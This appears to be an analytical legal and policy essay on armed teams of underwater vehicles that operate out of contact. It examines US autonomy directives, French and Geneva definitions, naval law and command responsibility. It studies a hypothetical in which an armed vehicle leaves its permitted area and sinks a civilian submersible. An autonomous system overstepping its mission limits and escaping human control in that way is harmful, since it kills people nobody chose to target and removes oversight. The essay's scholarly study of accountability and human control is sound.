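The two versions differ more when the behaviour is a mistake. Suppose D asks shore for permission to fire and a programming error makes it treat an expired timer as approval. Under the 2012 text, D would break a specific design rule, and a tester who read the rule would know to cut the link and see what D did. Under the 2023 text, the error falls under a general duty to minimise failures, because nobody intended D to be autonomous. That duty does cover the error, since the glossary lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, but a general duty is easier to overlook than a specific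 rule, especially in a hurried programme.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text required a weapon to complete its engagements in a time consistent with the commander's intentions. The 2023 text usefully adds a geographic area and other constraints. A weapon that can't stay within them must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. D can't get input while it is out of communication, so it has to end the engagement. This comes close to making some mission limits compulsory. But the requirement applies to engagements, so it doesn't cover a vehicle that leaves its square to follow a contact without engaging it.

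Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 text drops several references to "control". An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The difference is large for a submerged team, because an officer can exercise judgment over a plan for days before launch but has no control over D at hour 9. A policy that requires only judgment is therefore much easier to satisfy by approving a plan than one that requires control.

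### What a "specific target group" allows

The 2012 directive did not define this phrase. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. The definition excludes a general class of target or a type of target, such as one model of aircraft.

This gives a team a lot of freedom once a person has chosen the group. Suppose a team had three armed vehicles and a person selected a flotilla of three submarines. The vehicles could auction the submarines among themselves and settle the order and timing of the shots, and the system would still be semi-autonomous. If the person had instead approved attacks on any submarine matching a list of sounds, the approval would cover a class of targets, even if the list were short, and the same vehicles and software would need a senior review.

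The definition doesn't settle how long a group counts as the same group. The three submarines might separate at hour 4. At hour 9, B detects one submarine alone, which could be one of the three or a sister boat that sounds almost identical. If the vehicles can recognise only the type, an attack would in practice be on a type of submarine, even though the person selected those three boats.

Someone might cite the directive's treatment of homing weapons to justify a looser reading. A "fire and forget" munition counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. By that argument, a team could be treated as a very slow homing weapon with the whole square within reach.

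This is a bad comparison because a torpedo run is much shorter than a mission. If a submarine that nobody selected as a target enters the square once every four days on average, the chance of one arriving is about 0.2% during a ten-minute torpedo run and about 12% during a 12-hour mission.

### Unarmed leaders and anchored weapons

The directive applies to a "weapon system", which it defines, following the Pentagon's dictionary, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment and means of delivery they need to work. By that definition the four vehicles could be a single weapon system. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, and A, B and C are unarmed, so a programme office could submit only D for review and describe the others as sensors.

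Assessing D alone would leave out most of the decisions. If A leads the team and picks the target, D only follows an order. A's order can't count as an operator's selection, because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person. Together, A and D select and engage a target without human intervention, so the pair is an autonomous weapon however D would be classified alone. In a team of peers, B might label the contact, an auction might assign the attack, and D might fire, so no single vehicle would meet the whole definition.

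*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for extending the definition to software that directs weapons. Its proposed wording covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, whether the agent is inside a munition or commands one. This would fit A very well but peers less well, because B selects the target and D engages it. The analysis also proposes covering any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include B but also a lot of ordinary sonar and mapping software. It would probably be simpler to review the team as one system and ask what it can do after launch. The terms are disputed more generally, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap.

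Some parts of the directive do suit a team. Testers have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include three harmless-looking orders that together send D to a contact. An approved autonomous weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Replacing an auction with the opinion-based method of Thota and colleagues might well require a new review. Raising the value of a contact from 6 to 10 probably wouldn't, although that change decided whether D went in the hour 9 auction.

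The 2023 version added an exemption from senior review for "operator-supervised" weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against other equipment. Operator-supervised means that a person can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. As an armed escort for A, D would not qualify while the team is out of contact, because nobody could step in.

Both versions exclude mines without defining them, which leaves a large gap under water. CAPTOR, which the US Navy introduced in the 1970s, was an anchored capsule that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one. It selected and engaged its own targets, yet a navy could call it a mine. If D settled on the seabed and waited, a navy might call D a mine too, and avoid a review that the same vehicle would need while moving. A sensible reading would limit the exclusion to weapons that can't move to a new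 position by themselves.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required yearly reviews after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to read.

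The memorandum suggests that the update will lighten review, because it refers to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and aims to speed up the adoption of AI. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. The four vehicles meet that standard only around their scheduled calls. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so neither a lead vehicle nor the vehicle that takes over when the leader is lost is part of it.

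Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter of 12 June, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an adversary might provoke it by manipulating a system the military had fielded too quickly. Friendly fire is easy to imagine with submarines, because navies keep the positions of their own submarines secret.

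Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would make the existing review a legal requirement. It would also require each system to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, supply monitoring data to the people in control, and record how it selected targets. The military would have to log failures and near misses.

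The four vehicles comply with the supervision rule if it only requires a system to accept supervision when there is a link. If the rule means that a person must be able to supervise whenever the weapon is active, no armed team could dive and stay silent. The records are easier to provide, but in a team of peers they are spread across the vehicles. If D sinks a submarine based on B's label and B is then lost, the sound that justified the label may be lost too.

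### Who sets the mission

In April 2021 the French armed forces ministry's Defence Ethics Committee published an opinion that distinguishes partly autonomous lethal weapons from fully autonomous ones. A partly autonomous lethal weapon may identify, intercept and engage targets, as long as commanders have assessed the situation and assigned those tasks within a framework they set. A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its mission, or change its rules of operation beyond that framework, without any assessment by the command. The committee accepted partly autonomous weapons under conditions but rejected fully autonomous ones, in part because they would break the chain of command.

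The American and French categories use similar words and disagree about common cases:

| What the team can do while out of contact | American directive, 2023 | French committee, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a flotilla that a person selected | Semi-autonomous | Partly autonomous |
| Attack any submarine in the square that matches a list of sounds | Autonomous, so it normally needs a senior review | Partly autonomous, if commanders set the list and the area |
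| Extend its own search beyond the square, with no power to attack unselected targets | Semi-autonomous | Probably fully autonomous, since the team changes its mission |
| Give itself an attack task that no person approved | Autonomous, so it normally needs a senior review | Fully autonomous, and unacceptable |

The French approach is most useful for the third row because it treats re-tasking as a problem before anyone fires. Under the American directive, the team could chase B's contact for hours without changing category.

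The French definition also concerns what a weapon is capable of, so it matters how the software treats the boundary. If the boundary is only a penalty in an auction, the team is capable of changing its mission, even if it never does. A designer who wanted to stay on the permitted side would have to make the boundary a fixed limit, so that the team can't change its mission.

The French approach has its own weakness because a commander can define the framework very broadly. A team ordered to "attack any submarine in this ocean until the end of the month" would have no need to change its mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to kill boxes applies to such an order, since nobody has chosen a particular target. The two approaches work better together, because the French one keeps the team to its mission and the American one draws attention to how the team selects targets.

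### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have held talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, but the talks have not produced binding rules. The expert drafting group has worked under a mandate to formulate elements of an "instrument", which could be binding or nonbinding. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that the United States had opposed negotiating new law and argued for voluntary commitments instead.

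The experts have a draft, known as the rolling text, which the chair of the talks revised repeatedly. Its 2025 versions described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. This wording fits a team well, because A, B and C would be components, D would carry the weapon, and the definition would apply whichever vehicle selected the target.

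The same drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ways they listed to achieve this included limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, geographical scope and scale. A person can set all of these mission limits before launch, so plan approval could satisfy the final rules if they keep this language.

How much it has to contain would depend on how governments read the word "context". One government could argue that a team nobody can reach needs tighter limits than a drone with a live link, perhaps a ban on attacking any target that a person hasn't named. Another could argue that less control is appropriate where live control is impossible. The draft wording supports both arguments, which helps explain why governments that disagree could keep working on it. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that select and engage targets without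 "meaningful human control", and by early 2023 more than 70 countries thought some treaty of prohibitions and restrictions was necessary. But the talks work by consensus, so a few governments can hold them back.

### An officer in command

The naval rules do bind states already, though their authors didn't anticipate ships without crews. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that meets four conditions:

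- It belongs to a state's armed forces.
- It carries external marks showing its nationality.
- It is under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list.
- Its crew is under regular armed forces discipline.

The definition matters in war because, on the traditional view, only warships and military aircraft may carry out attacks at sea. The rule grew out of the effort to suppress privateers, private ships that attacked enemy trade with a government's licence. States wanted everyone who used force at sea to be under an officer who answered to a government. (Whether that officer is liable for what the ship does is a separate question, which belongs to command responsibility.)

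Article 29 applies to one ship at a time. If the four vehicles were warships, each would need an officer in command, and A couldn't fill that role for the others because a machine can't hold a commission. The article doesn't expressly prevent a navy from listing one officer on shore as commander of all four, or expressly require the officer to be on board. The crew requirement is harder to meet, but according to the 2022 edition of the US Navy's legal handbook, people can do the crew's work remotely.

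That argument is strongest for a surface vessel under continuous radio control, because remote work needs a communications link. For a team that calls in twice a day, the dispute is over what "under the command" of an officer means. If command means legal authority, the officer on shore keeps command of the four vehicles for all 12 hours, even when they are silent, and approving the plan would be enough. The objection is that the condition would then require almost nothing, since a navy could meet it by writing a name on a list. Admirals in the age of sail also went months without news of their ships, but every ship had a captain aboard who could refuse to fire.

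The rules on precautions in attack mention planners more explicitly. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that legal and naval experts published in 1994, places duties on those who "plan, decide upon or execute an attack". They must do what is feasible to find out what else is in the area and to limit attacks to military objectives. A person who approves a plan can do much of that beforehand. But an attack must also stop as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive, and at hour 9 only D can detect this. A plan that permits an attack therefore has to include conditions for calling it off that D can recognise by itself.

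### Mines that drift and torpedoes that miss

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII covers weapons that have left human control. It forbids three things:

- Laying unanchored automatic contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.
- Laying anchored automatic contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose.
- Using torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

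These rules address individual weapons. They don't directly cover D, which is neither a contact mine nor a torpedo, but they do cover any torpedo that D fires. The convention formally applies only if every state in the war is a party to it, but courts and experts have treated its principles as applying more broadly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on them when it ruled against the United States over mines laid without warning off Nicaragua. The San Remo Manual applies the one-hour limit to free-floating mines in general and requires torpedoes to sink or become harmless at the end of their run.

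If the one-hour rule were applied to D by analogy, D's weapon would have to be safe by about hour 1, because the team dives and loses contact near the start of the mission. That is eight hours before B hears anything. The rule refers to control by the person who laid the mine, so orders from A wouldn't extend the time.

This analogy is weaker while D can steer, stay inside a boundary and hold its fire. A drifting mine is dangerous because it goes wherever the current takes it and explodes against whatever it touches. The passage of an hour doesn't make D indiscriminate in the same way. But if D loses track of its own position, or can no longer tell one contact from another, it becomes much more like a drifting mine, and the old rule suggests making the weapon safe.

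The convention also requires states that stop monitoring their mines to warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. If D counted as a mine, the navy might have to announce the square. The warning would protect fishing boats but also let the submarine avoid the area.

### Vessel or weapon?

Much of what the law requires depends on whether an armed underwater vehicle is itself a ship or only something that a ship uses. The Law of the Sea Convention doesn't define a ship. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater glider that was collecting ocean data off the Philippines. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", while China's defence ministry called it an unidentified device. China returned it within days, but the legal question remained unsettled. The Pentagon's term doesn't imply that the glider was a warship, because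 unarmed government ships on non-commercial service also have immunity.

For D, the two answers lead to quite different results:

| Issue | If D is a vessel | If D is a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it to attack | A navy, if D qualifies as a warship under an officer's command | The warship or other lawful force that releases it |
| When a person decides to use force | When D fires, or when an officer approves the conditions for firing | When D leaves the mother ship |
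| Going out of contact | The officer's authority continues, at least on paper | D may have to become harmless, if the 1907 rules apply by analogy |
| Entering another state's territorial sea in peacetime | D has to surface and show its flag to claim innocent passage | D has no right of passage |
| What A is, when it leads | Another vessel, which needs an officer of its own | Part of the weapon's guidance |

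Treating D as a vessel usefully keeps a named officer attached to it for the whole mission, but it also makes some re-tasking a legal problem in itself. If A sends the team after a contact and the contact enters a neighbouring state's waters, following it submerged could breach that state's rights even if nobody fires.

Treating D as a weapon simplifies the law on who may attack, because a warship is clearly allowed to use weapons. It also means that the whole decision is made at launch. The person who releases D has used force in the legal sense, and the next 12 hours count as the weapon's flight time. That is hard to accept for a vehicle that might search, find nothing and come home. It is even harder to accept if the vehicle can change its own target on the way, because the person who launched it would then have approved an attack on something they had never considered.

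The more natural test is what the vehicle does with its explosives. D carries a torpedo and returns, so it resembles a vessel and the torpedo is the weapon. Excalibur fits this description. The Royal Navy gives it the prefix XV, for "experimental vessel", though a prefix doesn't decide its legal status. A vehicle that carries a charge into its target and explodes is much closer to a torpedo, even if it spends a day finding the target.

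A team could contain both vessels and weapons. Suppose A is a reusable vehicle that leads three followers, each built to explode against a submarine. A would be a vessel, with an officer on shore in command, and the followers would be its weapons. If A is lost, the usual order of succession makes B, one of the followers, the leader. A weapon would then direct two other weapons, with no vessel leading them and no officer in command. The planners could leave the followers off the list of successors and have each one make its charge safe within a fixed time of losing A. An hour would match the 1907 rule for drifting mines, but a follower that had already begun its final run would need a much shorter limit.

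## Who answers for what the team did?

Suppose the four vehicles kill people who were never a lawful target. The officer on shore had signed the wider plan, which let D attack any submarine inside the square if its sounds matched a list. D followed B's contact outside the square. At about hour 11.5 the contact turned back in and matched the list, and D sank it. It was a civilian research submersible carrying three scientists, whose institute had announced the dive in a public notice to shipping two weeks earlier.

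The officer learns of the attack at hour 12. People who then ask who is accountable may want an explanation, someone to blame, or someone a court can hold liable, and the answer can differ for each.

### Explanation, blame and liability

An explanation sets out what happened and why. Investigators might correctly establish that the sonar software mislabelled the submersible and that the auction treated the boundary as a small deduction, and still find that everyone involved had acted sensibly. Blame requires a person who could and should have acted differently, while legal liability requires a rule that the person broke and enough proof to satisfy that rule.

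In June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald hit a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), a study by a US Navy lawyer, describes the case. The captain had left the bridge for the night. The officer in charge there failed to manoeuvre and, against Navy procedure, didn't call the captain. The explanation therefore lay mostly on the bridge, but the Navy also charged the captain and removed both the captain and commanders at three levels above the ship. It later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance.

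US Navy regulations call a captain's responsibility "absolute", and delegating a decision doesn't reduce it. Pyle imagines the same collision with an automatic navigation system in place of the bridge officer and argues that the captain should be just as responsible. The advantage is that a navy always knows whom to remove. But dismissing a captain under this rule neither proves fault nor amounts to a criminal conviction.

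### Five candidates

| Candidate | What they decided | Their best defence | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer who approved the plan | D may attack submarines in the square that match the list | D was in position only because it had broken the limits | They never checked notices to shipping |
| The officer who released the team | The vehicles were fit to go that day | They carried out an approved plan | They knew of a sonar fault |
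| The authors of the task values and bidding rule | A contact is worth 10, and leaving the square costs a few points | They wrote the rule for unarmed searches | They knew that D would carry a torpedo |
| The maker | How the software labels sounds | The software met the navy's specification | It concealed a known error |
| The state | The navy may use such teams | Nobody intended this attack | The vehicles belonged to its navy |

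Each defence in the table is reasonable, and most of them point to somebody else in it.

The state is in some ways the easiest party to hold responsible, because it can pay compensation without anyone first identifying the person at fault. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes several obstacles. An unpredictable machine's actions can be hard to attribute to a state, victims often face state immunity, and the evidence may be classified. Attribution looks like a smaller problem than the article suggests, since a navy is part of the state whether or not a person was directing D. Immunity and secrecy are more serious, and secrecy might mean that the scientists' families never see the software that mislabelled the submersible.

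### Command responsibility, element by element

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that holds a superior liable for subordinates' crimes the superior should have prevented or punished. Its modern form goes back to its best-known case, the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita by an American military commission. Yamashita's troops had killed an estimated 35,000 civilians in the Philippines. The defence argued that the American advance had broken Yamashita's communications and that he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them. This defence failed. The commission sentenced him to death, and the US Supreme Court let the sentence stand.

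Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, contains the version that lawyers cite most often. (The United States, China and Russia aren't parties, but customary law has a similar rule.) Going by the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a prosecutor would have to prove five things against the officer who signed the plan:

- A crime by the officer's forces: war crimes normally require intent or knowledge, and D has neither. "Forces" has also always meant people.
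- Effective command and control: courts look for a practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. The officer could have prevented this attack before launch but not at hour 11.5, and nobody can punish D.
- Knowledge: the officer knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing such crimes or about to. This element suits the case fairly well, since the officer could have read the notice to shipping and asked how the software labels a research submersible.
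- Failure to act: the officer didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures. A fixed boundary in D's software would have been one.
- A causal link: the crime happened "as a result" of the officer's failure to exercise proper control. Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* reports some doubt about whether the doctrine in general needs this link, but finds the treaty's wording clear.

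The causal link may even be easier to prove with machines. Investigators can't test whether a stricter general would have prevented a massacre, but they can rerun the vehicles' software with a fixed boundary and see whether D still fires.

The case nevertheless fails at the first element, because machines can't commit crimes. The doctrine therefore applies to D only by analogy, though it would still apply to people. If the officer who released the team knew that D couldn't tell civilian submersibles from enemy submarines, releasing D might be a crime, and a superior who knew and did nothing could be liable for it.

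In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, the lawyers Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that courts accept the analogy and treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". They write mainly about software that recommends targets to people, such as the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel. A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design and test the system properly, and the duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and having a way to override it. The people behind the system would face discipline. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders in effect, each in charge of a different layer.

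The proposal's main strength is its "should have known" standard of fault, which would cover an officer who was merely careless. That matters a great deal for approvals given long before an attack. But no one can monitor or override D while it is out of contact, so a duty that depends on doing so gives little guidance to the officer who signed the plan.

The doctrine probably cannot be stretched to treat a programmer as a commander. A civilian who wrote the bidding rule has no authority over the team at sea. Even if a court found such authority, Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a stricter test for non-military superiors. According to CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, so carelessness alone would not make a civilian liable. The Statute also forbids judges to extend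 the definition of a crime by analogy, and any defendant would ask for the same caution here. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, may well be right that the doctrine will have to change for distributed and cooperative systems, but a treaty amendment would be safer than a creative judgment.

### Liability for ordering the attack

Prosecutors could instead charge the officer with the officer's own crime, such as ordering an attack on civilians. That order is criminal whether a sailor or a machine carries it out, so the charge doesn't require a guilty subordinate.

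*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the example of an operator who uses a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants in a place where the two are mixed. The operator has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has any commander who ordered it. Superiors who knew and did nothing are also liable. Designers are liable only if they built the system to commit war crimes.

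A prosecutor's case against the officer who signed the plan would depend on what the officer knew. It would be serious if they had read the notice and seen tests in which D confused research submersibles with enemy submarines, but weak if they hadn't looked. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that contributing to an attack isn't enough without intent, knowledge or recklessness.

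A careless officer would therefore usually not be liable under either doctrine. Command responsibility can apply to carelessness, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. Direct liability doesn't depend on a subordinate's crime, but it usually requires more than carelessness. National military law can fill some of this gap, since many armed forces punish neglect of duty. But the officer would be punished for preparing a plan badly, and the families might reasonably feel that this had little to do with the three deaths.

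### Three duties for a commander

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, suggests using command responsibility to design weapons as well as to judge people afterwards. Miller defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders don't fire every weapon themselves, so this control applies to the operation as a whole. A weapon's design must let commanders understand and explain to their forces what the weapon can and can't do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

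Miller's main example is a weapon that hunts tanks and misidentifies vehicles slightly more often than a person would. The commander can restrict it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. If the weapon might lose contact, the commander decides beforehand whether it should keep attacking or stop. If the weapon can't take that instruction, the commander should normally plan as though it were fully autonomous.

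The four vehicles fail this standard before they leave port. The commander can't limit where the team operates, because a high enough bid in the auction can override the boundary. The officer would also need to know how often the list of sounds matches a civilian vessel in these waters. The team is out of contact nearly all the time, so its most important order is the one for lost communications.

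The proposal is weakest on unforeseeable actions. Miller accepts that a commander isn't liable for them, but argues that this excuse works only once, because the first failure warns everybody. That is sensible for a bomb with a faulty guidance system, but a team can fail in many more ways. This time B's label, the value of the task and a contact that turned round combined to kill three people. Next time it might be C's label and a dead battery, and the navy could call that a first failure too. The argument works for teams only if investigators describe the failure broadly, for example as "an armed vehicle stayed outside its limits and kept its permission to attack".

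### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the deaths autonomous weapons would cause. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The programmer may have warned of the system's limits, and an autonomous system makes choices its programmer didn't foresee. The commander doesn't choose the target. The machine can't be responsible, because punishment means nothing to it. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who can act beyond their commander's control without being fully responsible themselves. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires someone to answer for each death.

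Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the premise is false, because a person always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. Pyle agrees that existing rules are enough, at least for a navy that already holds captains responsible for almost everything. This view has some merit, since courts have long held people liable for injuries from spring guns, which they set up and left to fire at intruders.

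But a person who sets a spring gun knows it will fire at whoever touches the wire, whereas the officer believed, perhaps with good reason, that D would fire only at enemy submarines. Identifying who launched a weapon doesn't prove that the launch was wrong, and Sparrow's argument is about launches that weren't wrong.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a better objection, that human mistakes also leave accountability gaps. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) sets out to answer it. If a submarine captain had honestly mistaken the research submersible for an enemy, there would probably be no war crime and no one to convict. By this comparison, D creates no new gap. The comparison is fair for criminal law but less convincing for blame and explanation. A captain can say what they heard and why they fired, and others can judge whether they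 took enough care. With D, others would have to judge the care taken by people who made separate decisions months apart.

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, come close to Sparrow's conclusion by a different argument. They consider meaningful human control the only answer to responsibility gaps developed so far. It keeps a person close enough to each ethically weighty decision to be responsible for it. They argue that a person who decides only when and how to use a system isn't close enough, and that the slow, unreliable link under water often rules out closer involvement. They conclude that a navy that insists on avoiding responsibility gaps shouldn't use fully autonomous weapons under water.

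Miller would therefore count the officer's signature as control if the plan was well informed and had firm limits in time and space, while Albrecht and colleagues would reject any plan as control because the individual decisions come later. Their position seems too strict for an attack on a submarine the officer had identified by name, since the officer has then personally made the most important decision. It is much more convincing when the officer has approved a list of sounds, because D then decides which vessel the permission covers. Albrecht and colleagues also warn against rubber-stamping, in which a person approves what they can't properly assess. This weakens their emphasis on closeness, because an officer who approves a launch from a 30-byte message is close to the decision but not meaningfully responsible for it.

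In *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, Tärnholm and Liwång (2022) apply these arguments to a fictional war between Southland and Northland. One vehicle watches a harbour, while another may attack designated ships entering or leaving it. Each works for three weeks without human contact, in waters with fishing boats, neutral territory and a demilitarised zone. Tärnholm and Liwång want people to be able to trace every decision back to someone's moral judgement and technical understanding. Like the Dutch advisers, they worry about a long delay between launch and attack, partly because it may make the attack harder to call off.

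Tärnholm and Liwång caution that critics on Sparrow's side of the debate tend to compare the worst thing a machine might do with what a person would ordinarily do. Sparrow himself, writing with George Lucas in 2016, suggested that telling military from civilian targets may be easier at sea, where there are fewer vessels and sonar can often distinguish them. A navy could fairly argue that the sinking of the submersible was very unlikely, but it would still have to tell the families who was responsible.

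### Does the team's structure change who is responsible?

One view is that the structure affects only how easily investigators can show who was responsible. People wrote every rule the vehicles followed, and the same people signed and released the plan. Whether A sent D or D won an auction, the officer could have prevented the attack by refusing to sign.

A mathematical definition supports this view. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines someone as responsible for an outcome if they could at some point have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. In one example, a dean can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean is always responsible, but no committee member ever is, because none can guarantee the result. The officer is in much the same position as the dean, and the vehicles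 are like the committee members.

However, this definition of responsibility can't separate a good plan from a negligent one, because even a very careful officer could have refused to sign. Blame depends on what the officer had reason to expect, and the team's structure affects that.

With a leader, the officer mainly has to know what A's software will do. With a hierarchy, the officer also has to know what C's software will do, and with peers, how several bids, positions and missing messages will combine. Justice in Conflict, citing the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, notes that greater complexity makes unpredictable behaviour more likely. An officer who approved a leader-follower team would therefore find it harder to claim that they couldn't have known what it would do.

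Unpredictability doesn't automatically excuse the officer who approved a team of peers. If nobody could predict where an armed vehicle would go, signing the plan was itself a risk, and the officer knew or should have known that. Although unpredictability weakens the charge that the officer foresaw this particular death, it supports the charge that they shouldn't have armed the team. Pyle suggests that a commander may bear less responsibility when a higher authority orders the use of a system against the commander's advice.

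### How many hands?

The number of contributors depends more on how a team combines decisions than on whether it has a leader. Suppose A, B and C each judge whether the contact is hostile, and all three get it wrong. Under Naumov and Tao's definition:

- If A's judgement alone counts, A is responsible.
- If all three must agree, each could have prevented the attack, so all three are responsible.
- If two of three are enough and they vote at the same time, none is responsible, because the other two could have outvoted any one of them.

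Requiring everyone to agree is like the two-person rule for American Minuteman missiles, which Naumov and Tao (2025) also analyse in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. After the president gives the order, two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, since any of them could have stopped it. The extra chances to refuse justify sharing responsibility, but sharing it makes it easier for each person to blame the others, which Naumov and Tao call a "circle of blame". They prove that when participants act in turn and know all the earlier moves, shared responsibility can be avoided only if, however events unfold, one participant at some point can settle the matter alone.

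That participant needn't be a permanent leader. Jiang and Naumov (2025) show in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that changing the order of decisions can sometimes leave exactly one participant responsible for a bad outcome. Reordering doesn't always help. If the three vehicles vote in turn and the first two say "hostile", the third can't change the result, and neither of the first two could have guaranteed a different one. Jiang and Naumov also prove that there is no efficient general way to check an arrangement for such gaps in responsibility. An engineer can check all 16 combinations for four vehicles with one yes-or-no choice each, but a hundred vehicles have about 10³⁰ combinations.

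The vehicles in these calculations aren't people, and Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and makers. If A, B and C run copies of the same software, one group of people effectively decided all three votes and could have guaranteed a different result, so the gap among the vehicles disappears. If three companies supplied the software, each can say that the other two would have outvoted it. Mixing suppliers therefore makes the vehicles less likely to share a mistake, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign.

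A hierarchy has a similar problem between its levels. Suppose A passed C the task without the boundary, and C chose D. A's developer can say that C should have checked the boundary, and C's developer can say that A should have sent it. In a human chain of command, responsibility can move up one rank at a time, as it did after the Fitzgerald collision. A hierarchy of vehicles has no people in the middle ranks to dismiss, so responsibility has to go straight to the people on shore.

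Peers may leave the people who set the task values more exposed than a leader would, even though nobody ordered D to go. The vehicles share a bidding rule and a set of task values, and no vehicle would have left its search if the value had been 6 instead of 10. An investigator can find the decision to choose 10. Whether the person who made it deserves blame depends on whether they knew that D would be armed.

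The structure therefore changes who is most at fault, mainly among the people who wrote the software. The signing officer's share of the fault changes much less, because in every case the officer approved a list of sounds without checking what else made them.

### Finding the decision afterwards

If the team has a leader, investigators can find a single order sending D to the contact. That order may mislead them, because the leader, A, chose D using software that may only have applied the planners' values. An inquiry that stops at "A sent D" would not identify the person responsible.

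The log also has to survive. Suppose each vehicle has a 10% chance of sinking with its records, independently of the others. Orders are in both the sender's and the receiver's logs, and every peer keeps a copy of the winning bid, but each vehicle's reasons are only in its own log, so there is a 10% chance of losing them.

| Structure | Chance of learning how D got the task | Chance of learning why |
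|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | 99%, from A's log or D's | 90%, from A's log |
| Hierarchical | 98%, from the logs of both orders | 81%, from A's and C's logs |
| Peer-to-peer | Over 99.9%, from any vehicle's log | 66%, from all four logs |

Peers leave the best record of who won the auction, because every vehicle receives a copy of the bids. But their record is the worst for checking whether D should have won, which requires B's report and every vehicle's position at the time. Vehicles could send one another their reasons as a backup, but they would have to omit most of those reasons on a link as slow as the Utah fleet's.

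According to Miller, commanders may have to severely restrict or stop using a weapon if investigators can't explain its behaviour. A complete set of logs would provide part of that explanation. Investigators would find the value of 10 in every vehicle, but the reason somebody chose it would be on shore, if anyone wrote it down. An advance control directive of the kind Devitt proposes could record that reason and the name of the person who accepted it.
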